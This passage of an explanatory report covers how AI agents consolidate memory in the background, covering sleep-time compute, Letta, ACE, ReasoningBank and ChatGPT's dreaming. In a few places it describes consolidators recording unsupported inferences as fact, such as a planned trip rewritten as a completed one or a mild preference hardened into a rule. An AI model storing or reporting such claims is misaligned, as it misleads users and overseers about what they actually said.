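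On both sets, sleep-time compute reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the test-time compute. Using more sleep-time compute raised accuracy further at a similar level of test-time compute, by up to 13% on Stateful GSM-Symbolic and 18% on Stateful AIME. For Stateful GSM-Symbolic, this meant writing several versions of c′ and giving the model all of them. Five versions generally worked better than ten.

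OpenAI's o1 gained little from the prepared notes on Stateful AIME. On Stateful GSM-Symbolic, the model did slightly better without the notes when it had a large test-time budget. Lin and colleagues suspect that conclusions in the notes that were irrelevant to the question distracted the model.

The big savings also depended partly on the model trusting its notes, because they came at the smaller budgets. For the smallest budget on the school problems, the prompt told the model to answer in one sentence, use the notes "rather than thinking on the spot", and recompute nothing already in them. Only at the largest budget did the prompt tell it to check the notes and recalculate any number it used. Trusting the notes is reasonable for a short problem whose context is complete and correct. But if notes about a person contain a mistake, an agent told to trust them in the same way will repeat it.

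### Sharing the cost between questions

Working on the context in advance costs something even if nobody asks a question about it. Lin and colleagues counted a token generated while the user waits as ten times as expensive as one generated at sleep time, since running a model for fast responses can cost roughly ten times as much. If K is the number of tokens generated at sleep time, N is the number of questions about the same context, and t is this price ratio, then:

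cost per question = K / N + t × b

Without the sleep-time step, each question costs t × B. In a made-up example, a question normally takes 500 tokens of reasoning but only 100 after preparation, and the preparation takes 10,000 tokens. The costs below are multiples of the cost of one sleep-time token.

| Questions about the context | Preparation, per question | Answering, per question | Total with preparation | Total without |
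|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Preparation more than doubles the cost of answering a single question, but it lowers the total cost once there are three or more questions about the same context. The paper's test, Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic, had about 11 questions for each of 1,595 contexts. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

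This saving depends heavily on the price ratio. If both kinds of token cost the same, the ten questions in the example would cost 11,000 with preparation and 5,000 without. The user would still wait less, but the system would use more than twice as many tokens.

The test questions were also well suited to sharing the work of a single sleep-time run. Another model, o3-mini, wrote most of them from the same contexts. For a problem about a child's toys, one question asks how many stacking rings are on the tower, which the context states outright. Real requests to an assistant may have much less in common. In Letta's product, the sleep-time agent also runs again after a few steps, so the compute for each run is spread over few requests unless its notes remain useful in later rounds.

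### Predictable questions and a software test

Lin and colleagues found that sleep-time compute gave a larger advantage on the school problems when the question was easier to predict from the context. They measured predictability as the probability that Llama-2-70B, an open model, assigned to each question given the context, and they sorted the problems into five groups by that measure.

The juggler question was the most predictable in its set. In the least predictable problem of another set, two people have 199 minutes to walk to a shop, and the context describes the stages of their route. A model could calculate in advance that the walk takes 90 minutes and leaves 109 to spare, but it could not infer from the context that they had already lost 48 minutes getting coffee, a detail that appears only in the question. The effect of predictability is hard to separate from that of difficulty because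 the more predictable questions were also far simpler.

The software case study was closer to an agent's ordinary work. Lin and colleagues collected 33 pull requests (proposed code changes) from two open-source projects. Each pull request added a feature and modified at least three files. At sleep time, the agent read related pull requests and explored the code. It then had to implement the new feature within a limited number of steps.

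Preparation reduced the test-time tokens needed by a factor of up to about 1.5 at low budgets, but at high budgets the agent did better without it. Lin and colleagues think that the prepared agent explored more files and so tended to edit more, including some it should have left alone. They scored each agent by comparing the files it changed with those changed in the original pull request, and did not test whether the new feature worked. A modest reduction in tokens on 33 examples, scored this way, is weak evidence that the method produces better software.

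### The missing test of repeated rewriting

In the paper's experiments, the model turns c into c′, answers the questions, and moves on to a new context. In Letta's product, the notes from one round become part of the input to the next, as in the equation M(t+1) = C(M(t), E(t)). The paper does not test this cycle. The model could make up to ten rewrites within one sleep-time phase, but the paper reports only on the answers given at the end and does not measure what each rewrite lost.

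Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real use can involve several rounds of interaction, with changes to the context in between, and leave this to future work. They also didn't test the method on conversations with a user. Letta said in its announcement that it expected conversational agents to benefit, but it mentioned only tests on mathematics.

### Memory files under version control

Letta has since redesigned its agents' memory. Letta's *Context Repositories* introduced the new system for Letta Code, the company's coding agent, and according to Letta's *MemFS*, all Letta agents now use it. The memory is a folder of text files managed by git, a program developers use to track changes to code. Git saves each edit as a new version with a short description and keeps the earlier versions. Files at the top of the folder go into the agent's prompt on every turn, and the agent opens the others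 when it needs them.

Letta has dropped its strict division of labour from 2025. According to its *Memory & dreaming*, the main agent again updates its own memory when it learns something worth keeping, and a user can tell it to save a lesson with the command `/remember`. Background subagents also review recent conversations and consolidate what is useful, which Letta now calls dreaming too. They run after a set number of steps or when the program compacts the context window. Each works on a separate copy of the files so that the main agent can keep working.

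Users can also turn on a review, in which the agent checks and revises the proposed changes in a second background conversation before they take effect. The review uses more tokens, and the agent doesn't ask the user for approval. It might catch obvious mistakes, but an agent that shares the subagent's assumptions could easily approve a plausible but wrong inference.

Letta provides a command, `/doctor`, for memory that "has drifted or grown too large". It checks whether notes are in the right place, whether they duplicate each other, and how many tokens they add to the prompt. "Drifted" here refers to how the files are organised. The documentation lists no check for drift in the sense used in this report, where notes no longer match the conversations they came from.

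A separate defragmentation procedure backs up the memory, then splits large files, merges duplicates and reorganises everything into 15 to 25 files. Letta explains that memories "inevitably become less organized" over long use. In 2025 Letta had cited messy memories as a reason for replacing MemGPT, so moving memory management into the background evidently did not solve that problem.

Version control makes rewriting less risky because the history keeps a note's old wording, which a person can restore if the consolidator replaces it. This only helps if someone notices the mistake. Git normally shows how a file differs from its previous version, and a reviewer looking only at that comparison would have missed the fault in the Lisbon note, which was obvious only beside the user's original message.

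*Letta*, an independent review of the platform's source code from May 2026, describes the same gap. A stored statement may not point back to the conversation that justified it unless the agent wrote the source into the note. The software can reject a badly formed edit or protect a block the developer has marked read-only, but it can't determine whether an edit is worth keeping. Letta stores past conversations separately and makes them searchable, so a person who doubts a note can look for the original exchange.

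## ACE and the collapse of notes that are rewritten whole

When a consolidator rewrites a whole memory, one bad rewrite can erase nearly all of it. Researchers at Stanford University, the AI company SambaNova and UC Berkeley recorded such a case in 2025 while testing an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on a new set of tasks. They named the problem context collapse. In their own method, ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), the model writes only small additions, and ordinary code files them among the existing notes.

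### A cheat sheet rewritten after every problem

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, had a model work through a series of problems while it kept a sheet of strategies, formulas and pieces of code. Each problem involves two steps:

y(i) = Gen(x(i), M(i))

M(i+1) = Cur(M(i), x(i), y(i))

Here x(i) is the problem, M(i) is the current sheet and y(i) is the model's answer. Gen, the generator, solves the problem using the sheet. Cur, the curator, then writes a new sheet. In the experiments both were the same model under different prompts. The curator never received the correct answers, so it had to judge whether a solution was right before saving the method. It could also correct or drop old entries, and was instructed to keep the sheet compact. A second version of the procedure first looks up the three most similar earlier problems, with the model's answers to them,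 and updates the sheet before attempting the new problem.

In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles on its own and 99% with the second version. Early in the series, it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination. The curator saved the program, and GPT-4o reused it for the remaining puzzles. With the same instructions but an empty sheet, GPT-4o solved only 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and went from 12% to 14%.

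Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 23% to 50%. The model reached 37% with an empty sheet, so about half of the gain came from the more detailed instructions. The notes added another four correct answers. But on a set of engineering questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 53% to 44% when it used the first version.

Suzgun and colleagues noticed an early sign of trouble in the curator, which sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying out the old notes. The new sheet replaces the old one, so the notes it stood for were lost. The researchers explained that models are better at reading long texts than at writing them, and suggested a structured database that the model would not have to rewrite each time.

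### From 18,282 tokens to 122

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated everyday apps, such as email, music and payments. At step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the curator rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no notes.

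One rewrite had removed 99.3% of the text. At the 5% loss per rewrite assumed earlier, losing that much would take about 98 rewrites. Collapse is therefore a different fault from gradual drift, and 60 steps without a collapse did not mean the next step would be safe. Collapse should also be easier to catch, because a program could compare the lengths of the two versions and reject any rewrite that shrinks the notes by more than, say, half. However, that check would have accepted all three versions of the Lisbon note.

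It is less obvious why the agent did worse than with no notes, since 122 tokens can't contain much bad advice. One possible reason is that the Dynamic Cheatsheet agent's prompt included a page of instructions on how to consult the sheet and format its code, which the agent without notes did not receive. Those instructions may have been a distraction once the sheet was nearly empty.

This collapse was a single event in a case study, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't report how often collapses happen. Dynamic Cheatsheet still scored higher on average across AppWorld than using no notes (51.9 against 42.4), so either collapses were rare or the notes usually recovered.

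### The pull towards short, generic advice

The second problem the ACE paper describes, brevity bias, affects what a model writes in the first place. Methods that improve prompts automatically tend to produce short instructions that would suit almost any task. In one experiment the paper cites, on prompts for writing software tests, repeated optimisation kept producing nearly the same sentence: "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That advice is sound but too general to help the model write the tests.

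An example in ACE's prompts shows how shortening a lesson can remove the detail that makes it useful. An agent has to count playlists in a music app that returns results in pages. It reads a fixed number of pages and reports 10 playlists when there are 23. The useful lesson is to keep requesting pages until one comes back empty. If a consolidator shortened this to "collect all the data", the agent would probably repeat the mistake, because it had already treated its partial results as complete.

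Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that notes should be long and detailed, and that the model can pick out what is relevant when it uses them. Their own evidence is mixed. They concede that some tasks need only a brief instruction, such as the Game of 24, where one rule is enough. On a financial test, raising the limit on ACE's notes from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 did not improve its score, which was 78.6% with the lower limit and 78.3% with the higher.

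A prompt can also include the wrong details. The ACE paper singles out GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, as a method that favours brevity. Yet the prompt GEPA produced for AppWorld included instructions to move files from March to a folder for Rome and files from April to one for Santorini, which are unlikely to help with any task other than the one they came from.

### How ACE edits its playbook

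ACE calls its notes a playbook. It is a list of entries, each with an identifying number, a short text, and two counters for how often the entry has helped or harmed. Three roles maintain it:

- The generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context and indicates which entries it used.
- The reflector reads the log of the attempt and any feedback, and works out what went wrong. It also tags the entries involved as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can revise its analysis over several rounds, up to five in the experiments.
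- The curator compares the analysis with the playbook and writes only what is missing. In the published prompts, its one available operation is to add an entry.

Ordinary code does the rest. It gives each new entry a number, appends it and updates the counters. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a paper on AI for education in Vietnam that builds on ACE, writes the update as:

P(t+1) = Apply(P(t), Δ(t))

P(t) is the playbook and Δ(t) is the set of edits. In ACE the model writes only Δ(t), whereas in Dynamic Cheatsheet it wrote all of M(i+1). Any entry that Δ(t) doesn't mention stays unchanged. If the curator wrote "previous content preserved", it would only add a useless line to the playbook.

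To keep the playbook from accumulating duplicates, the program compares the entries' embeddings and merges those that are too similar. It can do this after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context window. It can also remove entries with a record of harm.

In this invented example, an agent checks expense claims. The first row shows the entry when the curator adds it, and the other rows show the playbook after two updates.

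| Moment | Playbook |
|---|---|
| Entry added | `[exp-00041] helpful=0 harmful=0` The claims tool gives amounts in cents. Divide by 100 before checking them against the limit. |
| After a correct check of a claim in euros | `[exp-00041] helpful=1 harmful=0` (same text) |
| After a wrong check of a claim in yen | `[exp-00041] helpful=1 harmful=1` (same text) |
| | `[exp-00058] helpful=0 harmful=0` Amounts in yen are already whole units. Do not divide them. |

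The agent divided a large yen claim by 100, although the yen has no cents, and let it through. The reflector tags the old entry as harmful, and the curator adds the exception as a new entry. But the curator can't add "except for yen" to the old entry, so that entry still gives wrong advice about yen claims. An agent that reads both entries should handle these claims correctly, but one that follows the old entry and overlooks the new one will repeat the mistake.

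Merging similar entries brings back some of the risk that ACE was meant to remove. Both entries are about dividing amounts in the claims tool, so a similarity measure could treat the exception as a duplicate of the rule. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried similarity thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90% on the financial test and got 77.0%, 73.9% and 78.6%. They consider these differences mild, but the gain over having no notes ranged from 3.2 to 7.9 points. The middle threshold did worst, so it's hard to tell how much of this variation is chance.

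### The gains, and what they owe to small edits

In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so ACE's gains couldn't come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. The agent's average score on AppWorld, across two difficulty levels and two scoring methods, was 42.4 without notes. After it built a playbook on training tasks, it averaged 59.4 if the reflector had the correct solutions and 57.2 if it did not.

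When the agent had to learn during the test itself, ACE scored 59.5 and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9. This comparison favors ACE, which started with a playbook from the training tasks, while the paper mentions no such head start for Dynamic Cheatsheet. Without that playbook, ACE scored 56.1, which cuts its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

The financial tests were FiNER, in which the model labels items in company reports with one of 139 types, and Formula, in which it does financial calculations. With a playbook built from training questions and their answers, the average score on the two tests rose from 69.1% to 81.9%.

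The best evidence against rewriting the whole memory is the team's test of ACE with and without its small edits. With the rest of the method unchanged, ACE gained 17.0 points over having no notes on the easier AppWorld tasks when it made small edits, and 3.6 points when it rewrote its notes in full. Most of its advantage on these tasks therefore came from leaving existing text alone, and much less from having a separate reflector.

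Small edits are also faster and cheaper. On FiNER, learning during the test took ACE about an hour and a half and cost $2.90, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 18 hours and cost $17.70. However, ACE's playbook more than doubled the AppWorld agent's input tokens. Model providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, which offset most of the added cost.

### When nobody marks the answers

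ACE's results without correct answers look very different on the financial tests. In the table, the model learns as it takes the test, and it either sees the correct answer after responding to each question or never sees the correct answers.

| Test | No notes | Dynamic Cheatsheet, with answers | Dynamic Cheatsheet, without | ACE, with answers | ACE, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 70.7% | 74.2% | 68.3% | 76.7% | 67.3% |
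| Formula | 67.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

Without correct answers to compare against, Dynamic Cheatsheet did worse than using no notes on both tests, and ACE did worse on FiNER. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to misleading signals that end up in the notes. AppWorld avoids the problem because the agent's code either runs or produces an error, which gives the reflector some feedback even without a correct solution. Labelling an item in a company report produces no error message, so a wrong label looks the same as a right one, and the reflector may turn the reasoning behind it into a rule.

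Oddly, ACE scored higher on Formula without answers than with them, so the absence of answers doesn't always hurt. The paper doesn't explain the result, but perhaps a faulty calculation is easier to spot than a wrong label.

The team also sabotaged the reflector on FiNER by instructing it to produce harmful advice at set intervals. When one reflection in five was harmful, accuracy was still 76.1%, compared with 78.3% for an untouched reflector. Accuracy fell below the 70.7% of a model without notes only when every reflection was harmful, and it was then 66.7%. These results suggest that occasional mistakes do little damage. But learning without answers led to a score of 67.3% with no sabotage, almost as low as when every reflection was harmful. The two set-ups differ, since the sabotaged playbook came from training questions and the other grew during the test. Even so, a reflector with no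 feedback can apparently do about as much damage as one instructed to give harmful advice.

Feedback also mattered in a later comparison by another group, Dylan Zhang and colleagues. Qwen3.5-27B completed 76% of AppWorld tasks with ACE notes written using correct solutions, but only 65% with ACE notes written without them. It completed 66% with no memory and 73% with logs of past attempts in its context.

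### ReasoningBank and the use of failures

ACE gives the agent its whole playbook, which becomes harder as the playbook grows. According to *DeepEdu-F*, ACE leaves open how to produce the edits and which entries to show the agent, and both can go wrong in practice. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead searches for the most similar task it has attempted and receives only the lessons from that task.

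After each task, the same model that runs the agent reads the log and judges whether the attempt succeeded, with no correct answer to consult. Depending on its verdict, it then uses one prompt to explain the success or a different one to identify the cause of the failure and a way to prevent it. Each attempt yields at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The program appends them to the store next to the original log and never merges or deletes anything.

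In one example, an agent has to find the date of a customer's first purchase in an online shop. Without memory, it looks at the "Recent Orders" table and gives the date of the latest purchase. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opens the full order history and finds the correct date.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, which has 684 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum, and on SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 bugs from real software projects. They compared it with Synapse, an earlier method that gives the agent the log of a similar successful attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

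| Test and model | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 48.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 46.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | 57.4 |

The agent also needed fewer steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 8.3 per WebArena task instead of 9.7. Most of the steps it saved were on tasks it completed, so it wasn't just giving up sooner.

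Learning from failures accounts for part of the improvement. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The lessons from failures added about six completed tasks. Adding failed attempts raised Synapse's completion rate only from 40.6% to 41.7%, and slightly lowered the rate of a third method, which extracts routines from past attempts. An agent given a raw log of a failure without an explanation may well imitate it.

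All of this depends on the model's own verdict, which was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To test how much that matters, Ouyang and colleagues took the true outcomes and flipped some of them at random. Results were similar when the verdicts were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, and best when they were perfect. This suggests that the method still works with an inaccurate judge, but random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones. A model that misunderstands a task will probably also misjudge its attempts at that task, in the same way each time. The lessons from those attempts would then all contain the same error.

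The agent did worse with lessons from several earlier tasks than with lessons from one. It completed 49.7% of the shopping tasks with lessons from one earlier task, 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for long playbooks, which is that the model can work out for itself what is relevant. The two teams used different models and tasks, and neither tested the other's method, so the disagreement remains open. One plausible explanation is that a playbook for a single set of apps contains rules that apply to most tasks, whereas lessons from the third or fourth most similar task on a website often don't apply to the current one.

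ReasoningBank and ACE avoid collapse partly by attempting less than a full consolidator does. Each new entry comes from one attempt, and the basic methods have no step that looks for what many attempts have in common. Ouyang and colleagues tested a limited version of such a step. The agent made five attempts at the same shopping task, and the model wrote lessons either from each attempt separately or from a comparison of all five. When the model then picked the best of the five attempts, the agent completed 52.4% of tasks with separate lessons and 55.1% with comparative ones. The difference is only about five tasks, but it suggests that reading several episodes together can help, provided the result doesn't overwrite what is already in the store.

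## ChatGPT's background memory

In June 2026, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users a memory that a background process writes from many conversations at once. The process has to work from years of unrelated chats, rather than the five attempts at one task that ReasoningBank compared. In OpenAI's own tests, each version of the memory did better than the one before. But the company has not published a test of what happens to a note over many rewrites, and it describes no way for users to restore an earlier version.

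### From saved notes to a written profile

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the post that announced the new version, divides the feature's history into three stages. The first, saved memories, launched in April 2024. (Some accounts say February, when OpenAI first announced it, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025).) ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI compares the result to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The saved notes also went out of date.

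In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, a background process that read the chat history and picked out things to remember without being asked. It worked alongside saved memories, and OpenAI now says it was never good enough to be the only memory. The company revealed little about it at the time. Willison (2025) could find nothing closer to an official announcement than a tweet, which said that ChatGPT could now draw on all of a user's past chats but did not mention a background process.

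The security blog Embrace The Red tried to work out what the new feature stored. Its post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* reports that the hidden instructions at the start of a chat contained a dated list of saved memories and a separate section on how ChatGPT should respond. That section is stored guidance in the sense used in this report. It began by stating that the notes reflected "assumed user preferences based on past conversations", which warned the model that they were inferences. Letta's default instructions don't ask for such a label. The exact contents are uncertain because the blog relied on ChatGPT's own printout of its instructions, which sometimes put items from later sections into the list of saved memories.

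Dreaming V3, the June 2026 version, no longer needs the list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes its output as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Prose can include the reason for a preference or the occasions when it applies. But a program can add or delete one item in a list without touching the others, as ACE does, while a fact in a paragraph is harder to change on its own. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the process edits single passages or rewrites the whole profile.

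### How a planned trip becomes a past one

In OpenAI's main example, dreaming changes the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip ends.

The company illustrates the benefit with a user who has come home and wants takeaway that evening. With the stale note, ChatGPT answers as if the user were still in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and suggests places that stay open all night. With the updated memory, it looks for restaurants near the user's home in Portola Valley, California.

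In the systems covered so far, a note changed because a new episode gave the consolidator a reason to change it. Here the user may have said nothing new about the trip, and the reason is the date. The consolidator therefore needs the current date, d, as a third input:

M(t+1) = C(M(t), E(t), d)

The new note differs from the old one in two ways. First, it includes the year, which is a clear improvement because "July" becomes ambiguous once another July arrives. OpenAI's other example, a birthday party planned for "next Saturday", becomes ambiguous within a week.

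The new note also records the trip as having happened, but the date passing is no evidence that it did. If the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the note is false, yet it looks just like something the user reported. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be true whether or not the user went. The mistake hardly matters for a holiday, but the same rewrite could turn a planned operation into a completed one. OpenAI doesn't say whether the process checks for signs that an event happened before changing the tense.

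Another solution would be to leave the note unchanged and have the model check, each time it reads the note, whether the date has passed. The dated list that Embrace The Red found would have allowed this. But OpenAI says saved memories tended to become incorrect over time, so the model evidently didn't do this reliably.

### OpenAI's tests and their results

OpenAI evaluates memory with three kinds of test. The first checks whether ChatGPT uses facts from earlier conversations in later ones. In the company's example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, and the user has to work out what is compatible. With memory, it has details of the user's camera, waterproof housing and both types of flash, and it names a part that fits.

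The second kind concerns preferences. If a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, the suggestions should be vegetarian. OpenAI also counts direct instructions ("don't bring up Stan again") and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco. The third kind uses questions whose right answers change over time.

| Test | Saved memories, 2024 | Saved memories and first dreaming version, 2025 | Dreaming V3, 2026 |
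|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying facts forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI presented these results in charts, and the figures in the table come from press reports. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives all the scores for 2025 and 2026. The two 2024 scores come from The Decoder. It doesn't give a year for the 31.4%, which is presumably from 2024 because the 2025 score was 55.3%.

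The most widely repeated figure is the rise in factual recall from 41.5% to nearly 83%, which NDTV credits to background synthesis. The numbers match the other reports, but they span two releases. Adding the first dreaming version to saved memories in 2025 raised recall by 26.4 points, and the June 2026 release raised it by another 14.9. The largest gain over the 2025 version was in staying current, at 22.9 points. The new version still failed about a quarter of the tests on staying current and more than a quarter of the tests on preferences.

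OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. Its post doesn't include the questions, their number, the grading rules or whether the same model wrote the answers in all three columns. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's underlying model several times between 2024 and 2026, and a better model would probably make better use of the same notes, so part of the improvement may not come from dreaming.

OpenAI's tests also grade ChatGPT's replies, not its memory, whereas *HaluMem* examines the stored notes. A wrong reply could come from a missing note, a bad rewrite, a failed search or a model that didn't use the notes it was given. A correct reply is little evidence that the rest of the memory is accurate, because there may be false notes that no question touched. As OpenAI describes them, the tests don't count invented memories or check whether memory makes ChatGPT agree with its user too readily.

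One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows why a good reply can be hard to judge. A user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's memory already included the user's interest in wildlife photography and preference for hotels with strong air conditioning and quiet dinners over crowded bars. The reply calls air conditioning "the hard gate" for choosing a hotel and describes the user's requirement as "unusually strict". It also ranks the city's hawker centres (halls of cheap food stalls) last because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating", although the version without memory had recommended them warmly.

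The user may have said all this in earlier chats, or the process may have turned a mild preference into a rule when it condensed those chats. Both cases would produce the same itinerary, and only the original messages could show which one happened.

### A cheaper version for free users

Dreaming was at first a feature for paying subscribers. OpenAI says it has since cut the compute needed to provide dreaming to free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them a version that met its quality standard. OpenAI also increased the memory capacity of the paid plans. The new version went first to paying users in the United States, but Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, presented the launch as even better news for free users.

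OpenAI doesn't explain how it achieved the saving, and the effect on the notes depends on the method. The company could have run the process a fifth as often, which would mean staler notes but fewer rewrites. It could have given the consolidator less text to read, with a greater risk of omissions. Or it could have used a smaller model, which might follow its instructions less well. The published scores are for the paid plans, so they don't show how much accuracy, if any, free users lose.

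### What a user can see and change

Users can inspect the new memory through a summary page, but the page doesn't include everything, contrary to NDTV's description of it as a breakdown of everything ChatGPT thinks it knows about a person. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the summary as a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The memory may therefore contain mistakes even if a user finds none in the summary.

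Depending on the user's plan and country, the memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, so some of its source text may come from other people. In 2024 OpenAI told Axios that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked it to. The help page now warns that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

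The available controls do different things, and some do less than their names suggest:

- A user can type a correction into the summary page, or highlight a passage and correct it there.
- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up. It does not delete the chat, file or email the information came from.
- "Delete and turn off memory" erases the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off, but keeps the past chats.
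- A list of sources may appear under a reply, with links to the chats, files or emails behind it. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply.
- A temporary chat neither creates nor updates memories.

The list of sources is probably the most useful of these for finding a bad note. If ChatGPT leaves something out of a document because of a supposed preference, the user may be able to open the chat that the preference came from and read the original words. Doing so would have exposed the fault in the Lisbon note. However, the list only helps once the user notices a problem in a reply.

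Removing a fact completely takes more work, because copies of it can exist in several places. The user has to delete it from the summary and any saved memories, then delete every chat and file that mentions it, including archived chats. Information in a connected app has to be handled separately. If any of these sources remains, the process may find the fact there again.

### Whether an earlier memory can be restored

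OpenAI's help page mentions version history only as a control for saved memories, on some plans and platforms. It describes no equivalent for the memory that dreaming writes. A user can correct a wrong sentence, but has to notice the error and remember what the sentence should have said. By comparison, Letta's current system keeps the old wording in its git history, and Anthropic's version of dreaming writes its result to a separate store.

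Users who have the option can switch back to saved memories, but this doesn't undo a rewrite. Replacing saved memories matters to people who used them as fixed instructions. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one of them calls the change "really disruptive" and says the old notes had served as a "lightweight configuration layer". OpenAI says that information drawn from chat history, unlike an explicit saved memory, can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. A rule that must keep its exact wording is safer in custom instructions, which the user writes directly.

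A user could also start the memory over. The chats stay in the history after the memory is gone, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns the feature back on. This is the closest ChatGPT comes to rebuilding the memory from the raw logs, which Zhang and colleagues found works better than continually updating it. But OpenAI doesn't say how much of the history ChatGPT would read, and any corrections the user had typed into the summary page might be lost.

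Whether errors build up from one pass to the next depends on what the process reads. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, argues that OpenAI rewrites the memory in place and that each pass builds on the last, but concedes that OpenAI doesn't state this explicitly. OpenAI's own descriptions fit two different designs:

M(t+1) = C(M(t), E(t), d)

M(t+1) = C(E(1), …, E(t), d)

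The first design updates the existing memory with the latest chats, so errors can build up, while the second writes the memory afresh from the chat history each time. OpenAI says dreaming lets ChatGPT "revise its memory", and that the new memory "continually updates a broader summary". Both phrases suggest the first design. But OpenAI also says the process refers to chat history, which would be true of either design. A mixture is also possible, with routine updates and an occasional rebuild.

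### What OpenAI has not published

Neither the launch post nor the help page contains the details an outsider would need to estimate how reliable the process is:

- **The model.** OpenAI doesn't name the consolidator or say whether free and paying users get the same one.
- **The instructions.** It is not known whether the prompt forbids unsupported inferences, as H-Mem's does, or invites them, as Letta's default did.
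- **The schedule.** NDTV reports that ChatGPT reviews chats in periods of low traffic, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention this. Without the schedule, nobody outside the company can tell whether a year-old note has been through ten rewrites or a thousand.
- **Error rates over many passes.** The published scores compare three generations of the product. They don't compare a new memory with one that the same version has maintained for a year.

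The last of these would be the most informative, because OpenAI says it built the system for use over several years. The company could measure it by asking the same questions about the same early chats after one, ten and a hundred passes, and checking the answers against the original messages. Users can't easily do this because they can't trigger a pass or save a copy of the full memory before one runs.

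## How losses build up over repeated rewrites, and training a model to limit them

How much of a memory survives hundreds of rewrites depends on how much each rewrite loses and whether that loss grows or shrinks with repetition. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that it grows. It shrank in the longest tests so far, but those tests left out the mechanism behind the prediction. Researchers at Samsung have trained a consolidator to make fewer mistakes by using a second model to judge every change to the notes. Its reported error rates are low, but they don't limit how much damage can build up over hundreds of changes.

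### The trade-off between size and accuracy

Colaco and Lahjouji apply rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compression that loses something. The rate is how much text the memory may hold. Distortion is how much worse later answers become because the model works from the memory and not from the full record. The best consolidator keeps distortion as low as the size limit allows:

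minimise D(C) = E[ℓ(U(C(H), Q), Y)], subject to size(C(H)) ≤ B

- H is the history, meaning everything the agent has read and done.
- C is the consolidator, and C(H) is the set of notes it writes.
- Q is a later question and Y is its correct answer.
- U is the model that answers the question from the notes.
- ℓ is the penalty for a bad answer, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.
- E is the average over all the histories and questions that might come up.
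- B is the size limit.

With that penalty, D is the share of questions the model gets wrong. If a model working from one page of notes misses 20 of 100 questions, D is about 0.2.

Colaco and Lahjouji also derive a minimum error rate that holds for any kind of memory:

P(wrong) ≥ (h − B − 1) / log₂ N

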